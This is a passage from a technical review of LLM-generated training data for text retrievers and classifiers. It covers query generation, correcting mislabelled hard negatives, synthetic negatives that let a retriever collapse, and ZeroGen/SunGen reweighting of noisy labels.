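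Of the 11 clustering datasets, long-short examples significantly improved results on only two, which consist of scientific papers and posts from the question site Stack Exchange. Across MTEB, the generated data had no significant effect on most datasets. Some small gains may have gone undetected, since comparing eight models with eight others can easily miss them. But four types and 56 datasets make 224 comparisons, and about 11 of them would look significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold.

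The 6.65 points for classification are hard to reconcile with the first experiment, where adding all the generated data raised the same base model's classification score by only 1.6 points, from 76.7 to 78.3. One possible explanation is that the other types of generated data lower classification scores, and long-short examples mostly reverse that drop. Springer and colleagues do not discuss the difference.

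They caution that a stronger generator might give different results. But Wang and colleagues, who used data from GPT-4, also found large gains in classification and a loss in retrieval when MS MARCO was the only other data. The trade-off therefore seems unlikely to come only from using Llama. Developers who generate data for one task should also test the model on its other tasks.

### Qwen3 Embedding: an imagined reader for each document

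Alibaba's 2025 embedding models use far more generated data, but their search examples again start from real documents. In *Qwen3 Embedding*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) took the documents from the multilingual training text of Alibaba's Qwen3 language models and used Qwen3-32B as the generator.

Each document gets an imagined searcher, so that the queries vary. A retriever first picks the five most suitable characters from Persona Hub, a large library of short descriptions of people. Qwen3-32B then chooses the one most likely to be interested in the document, along with a type of query (such as keywords, a yes-or-no question or a request for background) and a difficulty level. A second prompt gives Qwen3-32B these choices and a required length and language, and asks it to write the query from the character's point of view. For a leaflet on amoxicillin, a pharmacist might ask about interactions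 with blood thinners, while the father of a toddler might type "spots after antibiotics".

The GPT-4 prompts varied at random, so any task could come with a request for a PhD-level query of under five words. Generation with Qwen3-32B keeps this variety but ties it to the document, because the model selects a character and a difficulty that suit the text.

Zhang and colleagues generated about 150 million pairs, including examples for translation, classification and sentence similarity. The pairs cover 119 natural and programming languages, according to the survey *On The Role of Pretrained Language Models in General-Purpose Text Embeddings* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Zhang and colleagues first trained the embedding model on all these pairs, then on about 7 million labelled examples and 12 million of the generated pairs. Finally, they merged several saved versions of the model into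 one.

They tested the contribution of the generated data on their smallest model, which has 0.6 billion parameters:

| Training | Multilingual | English | Chinese | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated data only | 58.5 | 60.6 | 59.8 | 66.8 |
| Without generated data | 61.2 | 65.6 | 63.4 | 74.6 |
| Complete training | 64.3 | 70.7 | 66.3 | 75.4 |

Generated data added 3 to 5 points on the three language benchmarks but less than one point on code. Training on the 150 million generated pairs alone gave lower scores than training on the labelled data on all four benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues don't report results without the imagined searchers, so the effect of the searchers on the model is unknown.

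### What a similarity threshold keeps

For the second stage, Zhang and colleagues took a random sample of the generated pairs and kept the 12 million whose two texts had a cosine similarity above 0.7. This filter needs less computation than round-trip filtering because it makes one comparison per pair, rather than searching a whole collection for every query. It will catch most queries unrelated to their document.

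Above that minimum, however, the filter favours pairs that an embedding model already rates as similar. A query such as "amoxicillin side effects in children" will probably pass because it shares the leaflet's subject and vocabulary. "Spots after antibiotics" is more likely to fail, although it is closer to what a worried father would type and more useful for training the retriever. The filter may therefore remove some of the variety that the imagined searchers were meant to create. A query that copies its document gets the highest similarity score, as with the quality score in *InPars+*.

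A threshold is also applied to each pair separately, so the same vague query could pass with dozens of different leaflets, which round-trip filtering would prevent. A pair with a similarity of 0.65 fails the threshold even if no other document comes close to answering the query.

A threshold of 0.7 may be strict with one embedding model and let nearly everything through with another. Adding 0.1 to every cosine in the loss formula above would multiply each term by e^(0.1/τ), which cancels out and leaves the loss unchanged. The loss therefore depends on the gap between relevant and irrelevant documents, and the absolute level of the cosines can differ between models. Zhang and colleagues do not name the model they used for the filter or report a version whose second stage was trained on unfiltered pairs. Anyone copying the method would have to choose a threshold by reading pairs just above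 and below it.

### SYNTRA: instructions that a model revises

Lyu and colleagues replaced the fixed similarity threshold with a judgement of relevance for each task. SYNTRA, their method of deriving instructions from about five example pairs and revising them after trial runs, also uses real documents. There are three sets of instructions, each with its own check:

| Instructions for | Check on the trial results |
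|---|---|
| Listing what someone could ask about a document and how the queries could vary | A language model scores the lists from 0 to 3, and 2 is a pass |
| Writing the queries | A language model compares them with the example queries and scores them in the same way |
| Judging relevance | A program checks that all the example pairs come out as relevant |

SYNTRA makes at most three attempts at each set, then uses the last version even if it has not passed. A cheaper open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, then follows the finished instructions for up to 10,000 documents per task. For most tasks, this took 2 to 11 hours on four consumer GPUs.

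One document in FiQA, the financial question set, explains why banks pay people to open accounts. Under the initial instructions, the generated query mentioned that the bank, PNC, expected to earn more than $100 from each customer, which only someone who had read the document would know. Under the revised instructions, the query was "why is pnc giving $100 just for opening an account". The revised instructions limit queries to 5 to 10 words and ban the document's technical terms. The generator must also invent a financial motive if a document has nothing to do with money, which could easily produce queries that the document does not answer.

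The relevance step is meant to catch such queries. For each query, SYNTRA retrieves candidates from the whole collection and scores each from 0 to 3. Documents that score 2 or 3 become positives, and those that score 1 become hard negatives. The document used to generate the query gets no special treatment and can become a negative.

The check on the relevance instructions would not catch instructions that called everything relevant. This problem does not seem to have occurred on the three tasks where seven people, including three of the study's authors, judged 150 pairs. The model agreed with their majority judgment about relevance in 91% of cases. They considered 22 of the 27 documents it labelled positive to be relevant.

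### SYNTRA's gains by task, base model and amount of data

Lyu and colleagues trained a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model separately for each of 23 tasks and compared it with the same model trained on MS MARCO. The SYNTRA version was better on all 23. Its nDCG@10 was 32% higher on Chinese court cases, 36% higher on scientific papers and 417% higher on SpartQA, where each query describes a spatial scene and the documents are possible answers to a question about it.

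The largest percentages come from tasks that have little in common with web search, where a model trained on Bing queries is a weak opponent. For four tasks, Lyu and colleagues also trained on queries from other sources, with the same method of judging relevance. Two of these were official training sets and two came from ReasonEmbed, an earlier project for searches that require reasoning. The scores are nDCG@10, times 100:

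| Task | MS MARCO | Other task-specific queries | SYNTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved problems that use the same theorem | 16.9 | 25.5 | 32.9 |
| Theorems needed for a problem | 11.6 | 23.1 | 22.2 |
| Python code for a web query | 32.7 | 34.9 | 35.6 |
| Database commands for a request | 56.3 | 63.0 | 62.2 |

SYNTRA clearly beat this stronger competition only on the first task, where it also had 53% more training records. The other three differences are about a point or less. Most of the benefit over MS MARCO therefore comes from having any suitable data for the task, and SYNTRA's advantage is that it needs only a few examples and about ten minutes of someone's time.

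Revising the instructions helped much less on the other four tasks tested than on NFCorpus and FiQA, with gains of at most 14%. Lyu and colleagues also compared SYNTRA's queries with real Bing queries for the same 10,000 passages. The average BEIR score was 42.9 with SYNTRA's queries and 42.2 with Bing's. A difference that small could be due to chance, so the safest conclusion is that the generated queries were about as useful as the real ones.

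The tests also have a small leak, because the example pairs for some tasks come from the query set used for evaluation. SYNTRA does not train on these pairs directly, but they shape the instructions and appear in the prompts. Promptagator's evaluation counted the documents in such pairs as missed.

Stronger base models generally gained less. Lyu and colleagues further trained two embedding models, BGE-M3 and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-Embedding. For the first three tasks in the table, the gain is compared with the model before this training. For the last three, which have labelled training sets, it is compared with training on the labelled data alone.

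| Task | BGE-M3 | Qwen3-Embedding-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese court cases | +0.7% | +4.6% |
| EvidenceBench (evidence in biomedical papers) | +27.6% | +1.5% |
| Search for scientific papers | +1.5% | +1.1% |
| Solved problems that use the same theorem | +40.7% | +2.3% |
| SpartQA | +5.5% | +11.9% |
| WinoGrande (filling a gap in a sentence) | +7.0% | +1.1% |

Qwen3-Embedding had already trained on 150 million generated pairs, so adding 10,000 or fewer unsurprisingly made little difference in most cases. The exception was SpartQA, a search task so unusual that the earlier data probably contained nothing like it.

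More data helped steadily but slowly. Lyu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 10,000 SYNTRA examples from MS MARCO passages and then doubled the amount five times, to 320,000. The score on MS MARCO rose each time, from 30.9 to 33.2, an average of just under half a point per doubling. Each size had only one training run, so the individual steps are uncertain. With InPars, by contrast, training on all the questions instead of the most likely tenth lowered the score, perhaps because InPars, unlike SYNTRA, did not check before training whether each passage answered its question.

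## Relevant passages wrongly labelled as irrelevant

SYNTRA checks its negatives before training, but most search data is not checked this way. According to *Hard Negatives or False Negatives* (2022), MS MARCO's annotators saw only the top ten passages from Bing's existing system and marked one or very few as relevant. They marked none as irrelevant, so developers treat unjudged passages as negatives. Methods that generate queries, such as InPars, do the same.

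Treating unlabelled passages as irrelevant produces false negatives whenever a collection holds more relevant passages than the labels show. In DuReader-retrieval, a Chinese dataset built from Baidu searches, the training queries have an average of 2.57 passages labelled relevant. The development queries, for which annotators judged the results of more and better retrievers, have an average of 4.93.

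Hard negatives drawn from a retriever's top results are especially likely to be false negatives, because a good retriever ranks relevant passages highly. *Shallow pooling for sparse labels* (2021) quotes a manual check done for RocketQA, a dense retriever, in which 70% of the top-ranked, unlabelled MS MARCO passages examined were "actually positives or highly relevant".

### How one false negative distorts training

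Wang and colleagues trained their embedding model with a loss that depends on the positive passage's share of a total. Each negative passage also has a share of that total, and a training step pushes it away from the query in proportion to its share.

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ARHN*, give an example from MS MARCO. The query is "what are normal numbers for glaucoma", and the positive puts normal eye pressure at 12 to 21 units. One of the hard negatives puts it at 10 to 21. Suppose there is also a real negative about glaucoma surgery, and τ is 0.05 (the cosines are invented):

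| Passage | Cosine | e^((cosine − 0.80)/0.05) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive: 12 to 21 | 0.80 | 1.000 | 0.554 |
| False negative: 10 to 21 | 0.78 | 0.670 | 0.371 |
| Real negative: surgery | 0.70 | 0.135 | 0.075 |

Training pushes the false negative away five times as hard as the real negative. Without the false negative, the loss would be 0.13 instead of 0.59, so most of what the model learns from this example is wrong. The two passages on eye pressure have nearly the same content, so the model can separate them only by details unrelated to relevance. A better retriever makes this worse because it gives the false negative a higher cosine similarity and therefore a larger share.

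### RLHN: a language model as the labeller

Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance*, searched existing, mostly human-labelled training data for relevant passages wrongly labelled as irrelevant. Their method, RLHN ("relabeling hard negatives"), uses a language model only to correct labels, not to write queries or documents.

Thakur and colleagues started from the BGE collection, 1.6 million training examples from 15 search datasets. Dropping 8 of the 15 datasets left 680,000 examples and raised the average nDCG@10 of E5-base, a retriever with 110 million parameters, from 0.519 to 0.529 on 14 BEIR datasets. Dropping only ELI5, a set of questions from Reddit, raised it to 0.525. They chose which datasets to drop by the effect on BEIR scores, so some of the gain may be specific to BEIR. The experiment also doesn't show that wrong labels were the cause.

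They then searched the remaining seven datasets for false negatives. GPT-4o-mini, a cheap OpenAI model, read each query with its positive and up to 25 hard negatives, and listed any negatives that contained enough information to answer the query. The more expensive GPT-4o rechecked the examples in which GPT-4o-mini had listed at least one negative. *Hard Negatives, Hard Lessons* (Thakur, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the study, puts the cost at no more than about 300 USD for the first step and 3,000 USD for the second.

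| Dataset | Training examples | Flagged by GPT-4o-mini | Confirmed by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO | 485,823 | 81% | 67% |
| Natural Questions | 58,568 | 55% | 33% |
| FiQA | 5,500 | 66% | 33% |
| FEVER | 29,096 | 27% | 12% |
| HotpotQA | 84,516 | 13% | 6% |
| SciDocsRR (scientific papers) | 12,655 | 16% | 3% |

For MS MARCO, Thakur and colleagues write that up to 56% of examples contain false negatives, but their counts (326,301 of 485,823) come to 67%. They also write that MS MARCO accounts for 91.6% of all affected examples, which fits the counts. They left the seventh dataset, ArguAna, unchanged because its relevant documents are counterarguments.

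### Dropping, removing or relabelling

Thakur and colleagues compared three ways to repair examples containing false negatives: dropping the whole example, removing only the false negatives, or relabelling them as positives. When relabelling, they dropped any example with more than seven false negatives because its query was probably too vague, such as "what color is amber urine?"

The table gives average nDCG@10 on 16 BEIR datasets and on the seven of them that have no training data in the collection. Qwen2.5-7B is a much larger retriever built from a language model.

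| Repair | E5-base, all 16 | E5-base, 7 unseen | Qwen2.5-7B, all 16 | Qwen2.5-7B, 7 unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.508 | 0.425 | 0.504 | 0.441 |
| Drop the example | 0.506 | 0.423 | not tested | not tested |
| Remove the false negatives | 0.511 | 0.431 | 0.502 | 0.433 |
| Relabel them as positives | 0.515 | 0.445 | 0.518 | 0.454 |

Removing the false negatives raised E5-base's score by 0.3 points and lowered Qwen2.5-7B's by 0.2, which suggests that pushing relevant passages away was not the main harm. The extra positives seem to matter more, perhaps because they show the retriever several ways to answer the same query.

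Removing false negatives may also have little effect because they rarely appeared in training. Each step used only seven of an example's hard negatives, and 58% of the affected examples had just one false negative. If seven are drawn at random from 25, a single false negative is included 28% of the time. Dropping whole examples removed more than half of the training data but lowered E5-base's score by only 0.2 points.

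The second check by GPT-4o added little overall. Relabelling with GPT-4o-mini alone brought E5-base to 0.514 on all 16 datasets and 0.437 on the unseen ones.

The gain on the unseen datasets is uneven. About 40% of it comes from Robust04, the collection of news articles, where the score rose from 0.442 to 0.497. On Climate-FEVER, which is not among the unseen datasets, the score fell from 0.391 to 0.367. Missing labels in the test sets may hide some improvement, as they did for ANCE on the COVID-19 test.

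On AIR-Bench, a benchmark whose test data come from language models, relabelling raised E5-base's score from 0.368 to 0.386. Training a reranker on the relabelled data raised its score from 0.575 to 0.583 on BEIR and from 0.479 to 0.497 on the unseen datasets.

One cheaper remedy is to exclude hard negatives that a reranker scores almost as high as the positive, but this worked less well than relabelling. Another is to train the retriever to reproduce a reranker's scores, much as GPL does. Thakur and colleagues found this about as good as RLHN, though it makes training more complicated.

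### How reliable the new labels are

Three people judged 670 pairs of a query and a hard negative without seeing the models' answers. Thakur and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement with the human judges, measured by kappa, was 0.320 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.390 for GPT-4o. If chance agreement were 50%, GPT-4o's kappa would mean that it matched the human judges on about 70% of the pairs. This agreement is modest, but the pairs came from examples with at least one suspected false negative, so many were probably hard to judge.

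Some of GPT-4o's corrections are clearly wrong. For a HotpotQA query about which of *Latin Mass Magazine* and *Saveur* is a food magazine, it relabelled an article about *Food & Wine* as relevant, although that magazine isn't in the query. In other cases the human labels are wrong. For a query about when the leading professional ice hockey league was established, one passage labelled positive gives only the year a team was founded (1997), while one labelled negative contains the right answer (1917).

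### ARHN: asking for the answer

ARHN, the method of Choi and colleagues, uses an open model, Qwen3-32B, and asks it for evidence before any judgement. The model first copies a passage's answer to the query word for word, or reports that there is none. It then ranks the copied answers of the positive and up to ten hard negatives. The ranking decides what happens to each negative:

| Result for the hard negative | New label |
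|---|---|
| Its answer ranks above the positive's | Positive |
| It has an answer, but a lower-ranked one | Removed from training |
| It has no answer | Still a negative |

The middle category covers partial answers and valid alternatives. For the query "meds that can cause irregular heartbeat", MS MARCO's positive passage lists several drugs, but the excerpt does not mention lithium. ARHN removed a passage on lithium's effect on the heart from the negatives.

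With ARHN's labels, E5-base scored 0.521 on the 16 BEIR datasets and 0.446 on the unseen ones, which is 0.006 and 0.001 higher than with RLHN's. Choi and colleagues' scores for RLHN and for unrepaired data match those of Thakur and colleagues on every dataset, so they probably come from the earlier training runs. Differences this small between two laboratories are weak evidence that one method is better. With a 7-billion-parameter retriever of their own, Choi and colleagues raised the score from 0.546 to 0.554. Relabelling alone raised it to 0.551 and removal alone to 0.547, which again suggests that the additional positives matter more.

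Copying out the answers helped a little. When the model ranked whole passages instead, E5-base scored 0.516.

Repairing labels with a weak model can make the retriever trained on them worse. E5-base scored 0.508 without any repair and 0.501 when Qwen3-8B did the relabelling. On average, Qwen3-8B turned 3.1 of the ten negatives into positives and removed another 3.9, leaving three, while Qwen3-32B relabelled 1.6 and removed 2.2. On 500 pairs judged by two people, agreement with the human judgements (kappa) was 0.312 for the 8B model and 0.373 for the 32B model.

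ARHN also relies on the existing positive being right, because its prompt requires any answer that contradicts the positive's answer to be ranked lower. If the article with the year 1997 were the positive for the hockey query, ARHN would remove the passage with the correct year.

### Hard negatives written to order

Checking real passages leaves some errors, so another approach is to have a language model write passages that are irrelevant by design. In *SyNeg*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o a query and its relevant passage, and asked it to explain its reasoning and then write three texts on the same topic that seem to answer the query but do not. The prompt varied the subject area, difficulty and length. For the query "what is bergamot flavoring?", GPT-4o wrote about bergamot in perfume.

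Such texts do not depend on what the collection happens to contain. They are also fairly cheap, at about 420 USD for 66,400 HotpotQA queries. Li and colleagues trained BGE-large, an existing retriever with 335 million parameters, on several BEIR datasets. The scores are nDCG@10, times 100:

| Negatives used in training | SciFact | FiQA | Quora | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 72.4 | 45.0 | 88.6 | 74.1 |
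| Retrieved | 81.1 | 42.8 | 88.8 | 70.9 |
| Generated | 77.6 | 41.3 | 85.0 | not tested |
| One generated, the rest retrieved | 82.4 | 48.2 | 89.3 | 75.0 |

The mixture did best on all four datasets. It beat retrieved negatives by 5.4 points on FiQA and 4.1 on HotpotQA, but training with retrieved negatives had made BGE-large worse on both, so the gains over the original model are smaller, at 3.2 and 0.9 points. Generated negatives alone lowered the scores on FiQA and Quora.

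The SciFact examples in *SyNeg* suggest one reason. The query is a claim about the gene DGKK and hypospadias, a birth defect, and all three generated abstracts mention their own irrelevance. One includes the statement that the research "does not directly relate to the association of DGKK with hypospadias". Real abstracts do not contain such remarks, so a retriever could learn to recognise the negatives by these remarks.

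### When a retriever learns to spot generated text

Two of SyNeg's researchers took part in a later study that found much more serious problems. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Hard Negatives Hurt*, trained Qwen3-0.6B on roughly 10,000 queries from each of four datasets. One is a Chinese translation of MS MARCO, and another is TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions. They generated negatives with SyNeg's method. The scores are again nDCG@10, times 100:

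| Negatives per query | MS MARCO in Chinese | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 random | 66.5 | 54.5 | 76.7 | 53.6 |
| 15 from BM25 | 68.8 | 55.9 | 77.2 | 56.8 |
| Up to 15 generated | 0.0 | 6.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 15 from BM25, 3 generated | 69.3 | 55.4 | 74.3 | 53.2 |
| 15 from BM25, 3 from CausalNeg | 71.8 | 57.2 | 78.2 | 59.0 |

A score near zero is far lower than would be expected from a model that had kept its earlier abilities but didn't know which passages were relevant to which queries. The score is probably this low because all the positives were real and all the negatives were generated, so the model could reduce the loss by telling real text from generated text without reading the query. This doesn't help in the test, where every document is real.

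Sinha found a smaller decline. After training on 10,000 MS MARCO queries, a small retriever averaged 0.359 on ten BEIR datasets with BM25's negatives and 0.292 with the combined negatives from four language models. Sinha's loss also used the passages of other queries in the batch as negatives. Those passages are real texts, so the retriever could not tell positives from negatives by style alone, which may be why its scores did not collapse.

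Sinha also found that most of the generated negatives were extremely similar to the positives, so some may themselves have been false negatives. The 14B generator's apparent advantage over the 30B one is doubtful, because at least seven of its ten scores are identical to those printed for the same model combined with BM25.

Zhang and colleagues identified two faults in the generated negatives. First, many were too general. About 24% fell into clusters of similar vectors that contained no queries or real passages. Of the texts in these clusters, 89% were generic, encyclopedia-like descriptions, compared with 64% of the other generated negatives. The better negatives more often changed a specific fact, such as a name or date.

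Second, the retriever learned to recognise even the better generated negatives. Early in training, a generated negative accounted for 0.058 of the loss, 1.34 times the share of a BM25 negative. Late in training, it accounted for only 0.00004, less than 0.5% of a BM25 negative's share.

Zhang and colleagues argue that the generated negatives kept pulling the model in an unhelpful direction even then, because their gradients (the direction and size of the change that training makes to the model) remained large. But the loss formula multiplies each negative's effect by its share, so a negative with a share this small should hardly change the model. The damage may instead have happened earlier, while the model was learning to recognise generated text.

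CausalNeg addresses both faults. A language model first lists what a document must contain to answer the query, then writes a negative that fails one of those requirements. For a query about events in 2019, the negative might describe events in 2017. The prompt includes real passages as examples of style. During training, an extra loss term spreads out the generated negatives' similarity scores so that generated texts cannot be identified by their scores alone.

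CausalNeg beat BM25's negatives by 1 to 3 points on all four datasets. On TriviaQA, the full method scored 59.0, compared with 57.6 for the new prompts without the extra term and 57.1 for the extra term with the old prompts, so both changes contributed. Even with the new prompts, scores on Natural Questions and TriviaQA still collapsed to nearly zero when all the negatives were generated. Zhang and colleagues tested only one small model, and larger ones may react differently.

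Other studies report success with simpler methods. *Modular Expert Merging for Biomedical Retrieval* (2026) reports substantial gains, particularly for smaller retrievers, from prompting a leading language model for hard negatives. In *Negative Matters* (2025), Pan, Duan and colleagues had language models write four negatives per query, from very similar to clearly different, and trained on the easiest first. With generated data alone, their model averaged 64.5 on MTEB, compared with 63.1 for the model Wang and colleagues trained on GPT-4's examples. Pan and colleagues also changed how the model combines its token vectors, so the negatives may account for only part of the gain.

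In these two generated datasets, a language model wrote both the positives and the negatives, so style was little help in telling them apart. Having the same model rewrite the real positives in Zhang and colleagues' data would test whether style caused the collapse.

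## ZeroGen and SunGen: text classifiers trained on mislabelled text

The starting material for a text classifier may be only a list of labels, with no documents. The program then picks a label and prompts the generator to write a text that fits it.

The method goes back to two studies of 2022. In one of them, Ye, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *ZeroGen*, generated film reviews with GPT2-XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters. GPT2-XL can continue a text but has had no training in following instructions, so the prompt is the beginning of a sentence:

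The movie review in negative sentiment for movie "Fist Fight" is: "

GPT2-XL writes each text until it produces the closing quotation mark. It also generates the list of film titles from the prompt "Movie:". Including a title in the prompt for each text raised the final accuracy on IMDb, a set of long film reviews, from 81.8% to 83.4%. The program picks positive and negative labels equally often and discards texts that are too short, are too long or lack a closing quotation mark. Generating 200,000 examples took about 12 hours on one A100 GPU.

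Ye and colleagues trained two task models on these examples. One was an LSTM, an older type of neural network that reads a text word by word. It had about 7 million parameters and no earlier training. The other was DistilBERT, a small transformer with 66 million parameters that had already learned from general text. For comparison, they also used GPT2-XL itself as the classifier: they put a real review into the sentence and checked whether "positive" or "negative" was the more probable label. The table gives accuracy in percent:

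| | IMDb | SST-2 (sentences from film reviews) | QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL, used directly | 80.6 | 89.2 | 60.6 |
| LSTM, generated data | 79.8 | 78.4 | 52.3 |
| DistilBERT, generated data | 84.3 | 87.3 | 71.2 |
| LSTM, human labels | 84.6 | 76.3 | 69.0 |
| DistilBERT, human labels | 87.2 | 89.7 | 88.1 |

DistilBERT has less than a twentieth of GPT2-XL's parameters but beat it on two of these three tasks. Models trained on human-labelled data usually did even better. The exception was the LSTM on SST-2, a dataset with only about 7,000 human-labelled sentences, compared with 200,000 generated ones. Using both kinds of data worked best. DistilBERT reached 93.4% when trained on the 25,000 human-labelled IMDb reviews and 200,000 generated ones.

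A task model can beat its generator partly because the generator's own performance as a classifier depends heavily on the wording of the prompt. Shortening the prompt to "The positive movie review is" lowered GPT2-XL's score on IMDb by 13 points. The same change to the generation prompt lowered the score of DistilBERT, which was trained on the generated text, by only 4 points.

### Why the label can be wrong

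GPT2-XL generates each token based on the text so far, in which the requested sentiment is a single word near the beginning. Once a review contains a few words of praise, more praise becomes likely, even if the prompt asked for a negative review. Ye and colleagues used a large classifier trained on human labels to estimate how often the generated text didn't fit its label. The classifier's predictions matched the labels of 83% of the generated IMDb reviews and 92% of the real ones. For QNLI, where the generated text has to fit both a label and another text, they matched only 63% of the generated examples' labels.

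Making GPT2-XL always choose the most probable token raised the agreement on IMDb to 99.7%. But the reviews became so repetitive that DistilBERT's accuracy fell from 83.4% to 74.4%.

The other study from 2022, *Generating Training Data with Language Models* by Meng, Huang and colleagues, used even more indirect prompts. The prompt for a bad review was "Rating: 1.0". To get a sentence that neither follows from a given sentence nor contradicts it, the program added "Furthermore" and let the generator continue. The continuation could repeat the first sentence in other words, which would make the label wrong. Meng and colleagues therefore generated more texts than they needed and kept those with the highest mean log-probability, the same score that InPars uses.

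Gao, Pi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Guided Noise-Free Data Generation for Efficient Zero-Shot Learning*, distinguish two kinds of noise in ZeroGen's data. The first is a corrupted label. For example, one review labelled negative begins, "The film does a great job of capturing the fear and battle" of American troops in Afghanistan. The second is a text irrelevant to the task because it is not a review or expresses no clear opinion. Their example is "The four-hour look at family dysfunction brings forth a richer character study", also labelled negative. The two kinds can be hard to distinguish, since this sentence could equally be a mildly favourable review with the wrong label.

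### The task model learns first and memorises later

When Gao and colleagues trained an LSTM on the generated IMDb reviews, its accuracy on the training data rose with every epoch (one pass through the data), but its accuracy on real reviews peaked after a few epochs and then fell rapidly.

The two curves separate because the LSTM first learns useful patterns that thousands of reviews share, such as "boring" in negative ones. After that, much of the remaining error comes from mislabelled reviews, which the LSTM can fit only by memorising their peculiarities, for instance that a mention of Afghanistan means a bad film. This raises its score on the training data but makes it less accurate on real reviews. Stopping training early limits the damage, but the LSTM then also learns less from difficult but correctly labelled reviews.

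### SunGen: a weight for every example

SunGen, the method of Gao and colleagues, gives each generated example a weight between 0 and 1, starting at 0.5. It adjusts the weights by solving one optimisation problem inside another, which is called bi-level optimisation:

inner loop: θ(w) = the θ that minimises (1/N) × Σ wᵢ × CE(f(xᵢ, θ), yᵢ)

outer loop: w* = the w that minimises (1/M) × Σ R(f(xⱼ, θ(w)), yⱼ)

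In the inner loop, the task model f with parameters θ trains on N generated texts xᵢ with labels yᵢ. CE is cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, and a text with a weight near 0 hardly affects training. The outer loop tests the trained model on M validation examples with a different loss, R, and changes the weights to reduce it:

w ← w − λ × (gradient of the outer loss with respect to w)

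The constant λ sets the size of the change. An example gains weight if training on it lowers the outer loss. Training on the Afghanistan review with its negative label teaches the model to treat "a great job" as negative. Most validation reviews containing such phrases are labelled positive, so the outer loss rises and the review's weight falls.

Gao and colleagues used a million training examples and 50,000 validation examples, and repeated the two steps 50 times. They then randomly sampled a smaller training set, favouring examples with higher weights, and trained the final model on it in the ordinary way.

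Earlier methods of this type needed a validation set with correct labels. SunGen's validation examples also come from GPT2-XL and contain the same kinds of errors, so the method depends on the choice of R.

### How a noisy validation set can replace a clean one

If the model gives probability p to an example's label, the two losses are:

CE = −log p

R = a × (1 − p), where a is a positive constant

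R is called reverse cross-entropy. Because the probabilities add up to 1, the sum of R over all K possible labels of a text is always a × (K − 1), whereas the sum of cross-entropy varies with the probabilities.

Now suppose that a share η of the validation labels is wrong, and that the errors are spread evenly over the other labels. The expected loss is then:

noisy loss = (1 − η) × (loss for the right label) + η/(K − 1) × (summed loss for the wrong labels)

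Since the total is fixed, the summed loss for the wrong labels equals a × (K − 1) minus the loss for the right one. Substituting this gives:

noisy loss = (1 − Kη/(K − 1)) × clean loss + ηa

With two labels, the clean loss is multiplied by 1 − 2η. This factor is positive as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong, so any change that lowers the noisy loss also lowers the clean loss. Choosing a model with a generated validation set then gives the same result as choosing with a perfectly labelled one.

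Take two invented models, one of which always gives the right label a probability of 0.99 and the other 0.80. With a = 1 and 20% of the labels flipped, the losses are:

| | Clean labels | 20% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| CE, model with 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.93 |
| CE, model with 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| R, model with 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| R, model with 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.32 |

Cross-entropy on noisy labels ranks the worse model higher, because the confident model's loss is 4.6 on each wrong label. R ranks the better model higher in both columns. Consistent with this, Gao and colleagues' LSTM reached 84.1% on IMDb with R in the outer loop and 74.1% with cross-entropy.

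Training the task model on R directly would be simpler, but R is hard to optimise. It lacks cross-entropy's emphasis on the examples the model gets most wrong, and it is almost flat far from a good solution. Direct training on R with a million examples gave 81.9% on IMDb, compared with 86.6% for SunGen. On Amazon product reviews and Yelp restaurant reviews, it did worse than ordinary training without weights.

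The assumption of evenly spread errors is unrealistic for a language model. Gao and colleagues also prove versions of their result for uneven errors, under stricter conditions. If the error rate depends on the class, the right label must still be more common in each class than any particular wrong one. If it depends on the text, the limit (one half with two labels) applies to each text individually. Both versions also assume that some model can fit the clean data perfectly.

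A generator that mislabels most sarcastic reviews would violate the condition for individual texts. Most sarcastic reviews in the validation set would have the same wrong label, and the outer loop would reward the task model for learning it. The proof also covers only wrong labels. It doesn't cover texts that are irrelevant to the task, which have no right label, or the kinds of review that GPT2-XL never writes, which reweighting can't add.

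### What the weights achieved

Gao and colleagues tested SunGen on eight classification tasks, with 200,000 generated examples for each. These are the average accuracies in percent:

| Training data | LSTM | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| ZeroGen | 74.4 | 83.2 |
| SunGen | 81.6 | 86.0 |
| Human labels | 86.9 | 92.3 |

GPT2-XL, the generator, averaged 77.9% when used directly, so the weights raised the LSTM's average from below that figure to above it. The SunGen researchers suspect that DistilBERT gained less because earlier training on general text makes a model less sensitive to noise. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) treats it as established that such models tolerate moderate noise and that errors tied to particular classes do more harm than evenly spread ones.

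SunGen's gain for the LSTM on IMDb is probably overstated. Gao and colleagues report a rise from 71.5% to 84.1%, but Ye and colleagues had already reached 79.8% with the same generator and type of task model. The later study used a learning rate ten times as high, which may have made the LSTM memorise the noise sooner. For DistilBERT, both studies report a starting accuracy of 84.3%, which SunGen raised to 89.4%, above the 87.2% from human labels.

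The predictions of a classifier trained on human labels matched only 5% of the labels on the 10,000 IMDb reviews with the lowest weights, confirming that low weights indicate errors. On Amazon and Yelp, however, the data SunGen selected contained more apparent errors than the unselected data. On Amazon, the classifier's predictions matched 89% of the selected labels and 94% of the unselected ones, yet an LSTM trained on the selected data performed better. Gao and colleagues explain that informative examples are harder to classify. Some of the apparent errors may therefore be the classifier's own.

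A simpler filter keeps the examples whose label gets the highest average probability during training. This raised the LSTM's accuracy on IMDb from 71.5% to 80.0%, but lowered it from 80.5% to 70.4% on Amazon and from 85.0% to 76.9% on Yelp. Judging by the classifier's predictions, about a quarter of the IMDb labels seemed wrong, compared with about 6% for the other two datasets. When most labels are right, a filter like this mainly removes difficult examples that the task model needs.

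### Training dynamics with current generators

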